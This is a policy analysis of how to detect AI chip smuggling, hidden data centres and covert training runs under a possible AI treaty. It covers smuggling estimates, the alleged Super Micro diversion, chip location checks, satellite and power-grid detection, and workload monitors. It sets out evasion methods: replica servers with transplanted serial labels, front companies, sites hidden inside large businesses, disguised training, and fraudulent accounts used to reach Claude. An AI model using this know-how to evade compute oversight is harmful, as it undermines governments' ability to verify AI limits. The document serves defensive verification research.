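An American company that wants to sell controlled chips to a restricted buyer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this includes sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for China. Since January 2026 it has considered applications for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter has to certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there, and guard against misuse by customers and remote users.

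Ordinary buyers in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence until November 2026, so the main check was the seller's due diligence, which means finding out who the customer is, who owns it, and whether it could plausibly use what it has ordered. Officials can also visit the buyer after delivery for an end-use check.

All these checks rely heavily on what the buyer chooses to show. A smuggler needs a front company to pose as the real customer and a way to make it look as if the chips stayed there.

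### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed attempt to estimate total chip diversion. It lists public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations, that add up to about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged cases account for almost 90% of that computing power: about 141,000 H100-equivalents from the server maker Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

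The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap in the records. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so were not necessarily smuggled, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up using an assumed detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that became public. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

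The assumed detection rate has a median of about 25%. Working backwards, 25% of 530,000 is roughly 130,000, so that is about how much of the alleged total the model treats as having reached China. Dividing 130,000 by other rates shows how much depends on this one assumption:

- At a 10% detection rate, the total is 1.3 million.
- At 25%, it is 520,000.
- At 60%, it is about 220,000.
- At 80%, it is about 160,000.

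Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The difference mostly affects the low end of its estimate of smuggled chips. The median detection rate also has a weak basis. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and the second matches Dyck and colleagues' estimate from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. But a tax office has a file on almost every taxpayer and can choose whom to audit, while BIS has no complete list of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI reasonably argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. Even so, one undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one would add 141,000 H100-equivalents to the total.

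Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to nearly 150,000. Its full simulation, which allows for a few very large sellers, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

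Combining the two estimates gave the headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their agreement provides limited reassurance because both rely on the same kind of journalism and some chips are probably counted in both. The 82% is also doubtful. Epoch AI chose it partly because every known case involved a middleman, but middlemen have to advertise to find customers, which makes them easier for journalists to find. A Chinese laboratory that imported chips for its own use would have no reason to advertise, and would be much more like an actor determined to hide.

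Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though the analysts called this data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model to 2025 and got about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model, so the three estimates are not independent.

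Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so they are far more common among AI chips than terrorists are among people. If 3% of chips were smuggled, and a check had the 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate from the earlier airport-style example, about 74% of the chips it flagged would be smuggled. False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem for chip tracking than for mass screening. Missed chips are more worrying, because 1% of the smuggled computing power in the median estimate, about 6,600 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit in three and a half days.

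### What the inspectors allegedly saw at Super Micro's customer

The largest American prosecution shows how a buyer can defeat an inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account, which has not yet been tested at trial.

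Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

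Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. The holds suggest that staff suspected something and that more powerful colleagues worked against them, although a commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme.

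For Super Micro's audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with nonworking replica servers. Some of the replicas were there again when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Before that inspection, according to prosecutors, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attaching them to the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say in their announcement whether it worked.

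An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers learns only that the boxes and labels are there. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have been a much better test. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, ten random checks would miss all of them about once in 1,000 tries. If a tenth were dummies, 30 checks would find at least one about 96% of the time. This works only where there is power to run the servers. A smuggler could also borrow some real ones for the day, but borrowing thousands is much harder than printing labels.

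An inspector could also have checked Company-1's electricity supply. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used the quantities of chips it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that it bought about 80,000, which would need about 112 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. A false lease costs almost nothing, but a power company could have told the inspector whether any of Company-1's buildings had a connection that large.

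The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first exposed the scheme. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so officials may have suspected the company well before the charges. Early suspicion would be a partial success, because the hold could have limited the losses, but it would not show that the warehouse inspection worked.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang is still at large. Sun's plea makes the government's account more credible, though it doesn't prove the case against Liaw. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has told investors that it was a victim of the scheme (Fortune, 2026).

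### When a company refuses to sell

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed. Shao is also at large.

The new charges describe a different weakness. Refusing a known customer does little good if it can order under another name, especially with help from inside the seller. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed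 on its own no-sell list that June.

Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to investigate fully. Nvidia has sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so an outside investigator would be better placed to settle the question.

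### Other cases and how they came to light

Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a Californian technology company, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipped the servers through third countries (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. If so, the case is more relevant to secret state projects than most of the others.

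Singapore charged three men in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the investigation followed an anonymous tip. Two entries on Epoch AI's list appear to cover this case, one worth $250 million and the other $140 million, with about 15,600 chips in total. The list also includes 1,776 H100s that probably reached China through the company Hao Global, according to a plea deal. They would have cost about $55 million at the 2025 price.

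Five of the 12 entries on the list seem to come from journalists who spoke to Chinese sellers and brokers. One broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to make sure the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

The known ways that cases came to light include an anonymous tip, reporters' interviews and a stocktake that found goods missing. No published case clearly began with an end-use check that found something wrong. Checks may still have stopped some shipments, because Epoch AI leaves out diversions known to have failed. For example, Supermicro (2026) said in May that it had helped Taiwanese authorities prevent a diversion to China.

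### Wider licensing and registries

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule restricting sales of AI chips abroad. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Sellers and data centres must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales already in progress have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

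The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. Epoch AI excluded rented chips from its smuggling estimates because renting was generally legal at the time, so the estimates understate how much restricted computing power Chinese developers could use.

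Licensing lets officials ask questions before the chips leave, and they might have noticed one buyer ordering $2.5 billion worth of servers. But Company-1 allegedly already had false documents naming it as the user, and it could have sent them to BIS as easily as to Super Micro. The order that prosecutors say went through a Japanese company would also fall outside the five-country list. Smugglers can move to countries with looser rules, though they would have to find new front companies.

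CNAS proposes requiring anyone who exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip to notify BIS, and argues that BIS could impose this without a new law. The notifications would amount to a registry of chip owners, which would help inspectors choose which serial numbers to look for. If a registered chip turned up in a Chinese data centre, officials would know who had last claimed to own it and could check that company's other purchases. The registry would not have exposed the Super Micro scheme by itself, since Company-1 would have appeared as the rightful owner.

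### More inspectors and paid informants

BIS's total budget was $191 million when CNAS published its proposals in June 2025, and CNAS supported the White House's request to raise it to $313 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million. The requested increase is only about 5% of the value of the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, so it could pay off quickly. But the government did send an inspector to Company-1, so extra staff would help most if they also tested the hardware, checked the power supply and arrived with little warning.

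CNAS also proposes rewards for people who report smuggling, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and has helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011. CNAS thinks several known smuggling cases could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, which would mean a reward of $20 million or more. A scheme like the alleged Super Micro one needs warehouse workers, drivers, brokers and office staff, many of whom would earn far less from keeping quiet than from the reward. Rewards would be less useful against a state project whose workers cannot safely leave the country.

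A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create such a programme. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress takes office in early January 2027.

### Making chips prove where they are

Chips could also report their own location. CNAS proposes software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and suggests that BIS require regular proofs as a condition of export licences.

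One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server, in Singapore for example, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away, so a chip in China could not pass as one in Malaysia.

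This would have been a strong check on the alleged Super Micro scheme. Dummy servers have no keys and could not respond, so thousands of chips would have stopped responding soon after delivery. Some honest owners' chips would also be unresponsive because they are broken, still in boxes or kept offline for security. But most of an honest owner's chips would normally respond, while nearly all of a front company's would not, so inspectors could visit the companies with the most unresponsive chips.

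Someone who extracted the keys from smuggled chips could pass the location check by having a computer in Malaysia answer for the chips. A state laboratory is more likely to manage this than a commercial smuggler. The check would not affect chips already smuggled into China, because their owners would have no reason to install the software. It also would not show who was renting a chip in Malaysia, or what for.

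Nvidia has strongly opposed building remote controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that "kill switches" and back doors would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. This is a good objection to remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the control could disable many computers at once. It is weaker against the CNAS proposal, in which the owner proves where the chip is and nobody else gains control of it. Nvidia could still lose sales if foreign buyers doubt that nobody else has control. Just before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia later developed optional location software, which is little use against smugglers because they would not install it.

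The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. BIS may not need to wait for the Act, because CNAS argues that the agency can already make such checks a condition of export licences. The November rule requires licences for sales to four countries in Southeast Asia, the region where Company-1 operated, so BIS could apply this condition to many more sales.

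Such checks would have to be frequent. At Epoch AI's ratio of price to computing power, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents. They could finish a training run at the draft treaty's limit in less than a day. A check every three months would probably have exposed Company-1 long before it had spent $2.5 billion, but not before it had sent China enough chips for many such runs. A seller could reduce that risk by sending large orders in batches and verifying the location of the chips in each batch before shipping the next.

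## Locating undeclared AI data centres

Smuggled chips are of little use until they run, and a running chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat. An owner who has got thousands of chips past customs therefore still needs a building with a large power supply and a lot of cooling. This gives inspectors who missed the shipments another chance to find the chips once they are running.

### Who can see a data centre

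Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well different observers could find sites with 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimated that a site with 10,000 uses roughly 10 megawatts (MW), as much as about 8,000 American homes.

Satellites can photograph any country without its permission. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for in the images because it stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and fans to estimate how much power a site uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures from more angles, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

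Power records would show a large, steady load, but a foreign inspector can read them only if the power company cooperates, and an owner can keep the load out of them by generating electricity on site. Internet traffic is a weak clue because the heavy exchange of data between chips stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

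Spies and whistleblowers can report on construction work and staff without the host government's consent, though that government can punish them. Sales records for the most advanced chips are often in another country, where the host government cannot destroy them.

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so 15% does not show how much a serious search would find. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit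 on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

### The 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can mostly be found if nobody is hiding them, and that detection falls sharply below that size. The main reason is that smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
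|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Outdoor air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Similar units: 43% |

The 10 MW site stands out because it has far more cooling than a building of its size would normally need. The type of equipment doesn't explain it, since cooling towers on smaller buildings are about as common as central chillers are overall.

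The best evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't show that small sites are undetectable. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might remain good well below 10 MW.

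Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. A country-wide search would also depend on its false-positive rate. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so even a 1% rate would produce about 59,000 false alarms.

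Power records could narrow the list, but a steady 10 MW load is not unusual enough to identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent checks. They are less independent when someone is determined to hide a data centre, because putting the chips in a factory that already has heavy cooling and a large power connection could weaken both checks.

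The threshold is also high compared with what a violator needs. The thousand H100s that could break the draft treaty's limit in about three weeks would use about 1 MW, well inside the range where the classifier failed. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than six years. Satellites are therefore much better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing the treaty's limit.

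All of these estimates assume that the owner makes no effort to hide the site. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to hide. They call the uncertainty large and give no detection rate. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

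### Underground and underwater sites

A government might put a site of that size underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that generate at least this much, so a state could plausibly power a hidden site without using the grid. Methods for finding underground construction may also be unable to tell whether it is for a data centre.

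A state could also try to hide a data centre under the sea. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Such a site would need 150 to 200 MW, compared with 0.24 MW for Microsoft's capsule.

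Seawater would hide the heat well. In the most demanding case Teague and colleagues considered, a 200 MW site warms a strip of sea 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules, so a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise to 0.3°C. That is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In very calm water, the sea could warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect.

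Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers, probably from 5 to 20 km away. Inspectors would usually have to place them inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so inspectors would probably need sonar images to confirm the source. The estimate of how loud the site is could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in sound power.

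Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to give itself away while building or repairing a seabed data centre. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which need similar hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships. A cable laid before a treaty took effect would escape this monitoring, but the chips would still need frequent maintenance. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a large Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Technicians have to fix many network faults by hand, which is very difficult in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

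Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Technicians can walk into a disguised building without attracting attention, and its equipment can arrive in ordinary deliveries. The comparison is convincing, but these advantages also make the search on land look harder.

### Training spread over many small sites

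A developer may not need a large building. Chips in an ordinary training run share results after every step, so developers keep them close together. In distributed training, each small group of chips has its own copy of the model, trains separately for a while and then exchanges updates with the other groups over the internet.

The draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prohibited unregistered distributed training, but MIRI found that each site could look legal by staying below the 16-chip limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting an unregistered site's memory to 1,280 GB. Each site has to hold a copy of the model, so less memory means smaller models and less efficient training. MIRI calculated that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and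 require five times as many sites.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that completing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 34,000 sites that obeyed the memory limit, but only about 1,300 sites with extra memory. A state already hiding a training run would have little reason to obey the limit, though adding the memory would take considerable technical skill.

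Parshall also asked whether power companies could find such small sites. Sixteen H100s and the rest of their servers use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling raises the total to about 26. That is as much power as 20 American homes use, so an ordinary house would be a poor hiding place. A business could use that much, but most businesses use far less at night, while a training site runs at nearly full power around the clock.

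About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Parshall checked how many buildings above 50 kilowatts use electricity as steadily as an AI data centre. Six of 796 did in a sample of real meters, and about 7.5 of 492,000 did in a model of the national building stock. Applied to all 943,000 buildings, the meter sample's rate gives about 7,000 suspects and the model's rate gives about 14. Inspectors could visit even 7,000 buildings in a year.

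Power companies have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But this method only finds electricity that nobody has paid for. If an AI developer paid the bill, inspectors would have to notice an unusual pattern in the meter readings instead.

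The developer could avoid suspicious electricity use by putting the chips inside a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips this way. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would take about 130 such sites. If inspectors visited businesses at random, about 2,650 visits a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. That is manageable, since the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The number of visits needed would roughly double if inspectors overlooked the chips half the time.

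Parshall counts the first discovery as success, but finding one site may not be enough. Sixteen chips would be legal on their own, so the owner could deny any connection with the other sites, although MIRI suggests that inspectors might find evidence linking one site to the rest. Parshall also sets aside off-grid power and assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. Both simplifications are reasonable for the US government searching its own country, but not for foreign inspectors in a country whose government is running the secret project.

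A violator also needs fewer chips each year. Parshall cites estimates that better algorithms currently make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in about two years. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 50% a year, the same reduction would take nearly six years. Newer chips also use less power for the same work, so covert sites would be harder to detect.

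### How long a secret AI project could last

No list of exposed secret AI projects exists, so we cannot calculate a median detection time like the four years for nuclear programmes. Parshall's figures allow a rough estimate for one method. The table assumes that sites of 16 chips are hidden among the 235,000 businesses and that inspectors always recognise the chips. The 10²⁴ row and the last column apply the same reasoning to cases that Parshall did not calculate.

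| Size of secret run | Sites needed to finish in two years | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one | Median detection time at 3,000 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 | about 23 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 | about 4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 130 | about 2,650 | about 5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,300 | about 270 | about 2 weeks |

Random inspections would work well against very large distributed training runs but would be almost useless against runs at the draft treaty's limit. Missing a run that small might not matter much now, but would matter more as algorithms improved.

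The people involved might expose a project sooner. MIRI argues that a frontier-scale run would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee their silence. But Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need only one or two full-time technicians, plus a few insiders at each business. If there were two insiders at each of 130 sites, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of talking per year, as this report assumed for nuclear workers, the chance that somebody would talk in a given year would be about 23%. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept tens of thousands of people quiet far more effectively than this rate implies.

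*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats confirming that there are no hidden data centres as a separate task for inspectors. It rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as unclear, and considers satellite images a less robust supplement. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well they lie. The authors are still optimistic that several methods together could work, but they were considering projects that use thousands of chips for months.

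Other forecasts estimate how long a hidden project would take to become dangerous, rather than how long it would stay secret. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says the group expects governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

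The 98.5% is optimistic compared with what public research has achieved. Epoch AI has traced 78% of chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, 5% of the total, to remain unaccounted for. Governments might close much of the gap with customer records and inspections that outside researchers don't have. But an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, which suggests that a determined buyer can already keep a large number of chips out of official view.

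The forecast of a decade is even more uncertain. A comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This 80% interval assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces its side competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that they are found later. That many chips could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, so the forecast depends on the hidden project needing far more than a few large training runs, and on keeping better algorithms from reaching it. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

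### Controlling the supply of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments controlled every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. Their argument depends on how few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production, and a secret factory that could replace the lost output would be much harder to hide than a data centre.

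This is more promising than searching millions of buildings. The smuggling record is not a strong argument against it, because under a treaty China would have promised to help enforce the controls. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that both countries keep their promises, and leave open how each would check the other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which a violator might be able to use instead.

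Controlling new chips would not reveal those already hidden. That stock would shrink as chips failed, but better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If training became 50% more efficient each year, a million hidden chips could do as much after five years as 7.6 million can today, before allowing for failures. Governments would therefore gain more by tracking chips now, while sales records are fresh and owners may not yet be hiding them, than by waiting until a treaty is ready to sign.

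## Monitoring what chips and AI models are used for

A government that knew where every AI chip was would still not know what the chips were doing. Many would be in legal, declared data centres, whose owners could switch them from inference to forbidden training overnight.

### Checking who rents the chips

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. The simplest check is for these companies to identify their customers, much as banks do before they screen payments. They can compare a customer's name, owners and means of payment with sanctions lists and company registers. The export rule of November 2026 already makes data centres ask whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. The House Select Committee on China urges Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which it says would let BIS restrict cloud access in the same way as exports (*Select Committee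 Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

Cloud companies have published little about how often such checks fail, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that sell access to AI models. Anthropic does not offer its model, Claude, commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, often through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Anthropic identified the accounts from their behaviour and technical data after they had passed any sign-up checks. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most, but has not said how much difference this made.

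Someone who rents a thousand chips for three weeks is a far bigger customer than someone who opens a chatbot account, so a cloud company can afford to check their identity more carefully. The company could still face a front company with convincing papers, as Super Micro allegedly did. Identity checks are therefore most useful for excluding known names and for giving investigators a record to search later.

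### Telling training from other work

During training, chips run the model as they do in inference, but they also calculate and apply changes to its weights. An inspector may therefore be able to recognise training from a chip's power use, without seeing the owner's code or data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine types of chip, and a program learned from labelled examples to tell training from the rest. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that were training, was 97%, partly because 62% of the recorded runs were training. If only one chip in 1,000 were training,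 the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of the examples it learned from. Average accuracy was 92%, but detection fell below 90% for five of the disguises and to 43% in the hardest case. The readings also come from the chip itself, so a foreign inspector would need tamper-proof hardware to be sure that the owner had not altered them. A cloud company can trust the readings because it controls its own machines.

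Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

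A program that learns from examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method in which an inspector records only permitted work on the owner's chip and a program flags anything that doesn't resemble it. In a day of testing, the program detected all 188 bursts of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

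A single false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 1,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,700 a day. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, as they would during a large training run. But harmless work missing from the recordings would also make many chips raise alarms at once. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of permitted work, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A site with a few steady jobs could keep its recordings up to date, but a cloud company with thousands of customers would probably struggle to.

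Bad recordings can also make the monitor fail without any sign of trouble. In one of Kimpson's tests, it missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Running known training as a control exposed the fault, because the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of it and a working one flagged 100%. The control did not expose every kind of bad recording, so inspectors would also need to supervise the recording sessions. Kimpson used one chip and a small model with 168 million weights, and did not test the monitor against an owner who adapts to it.

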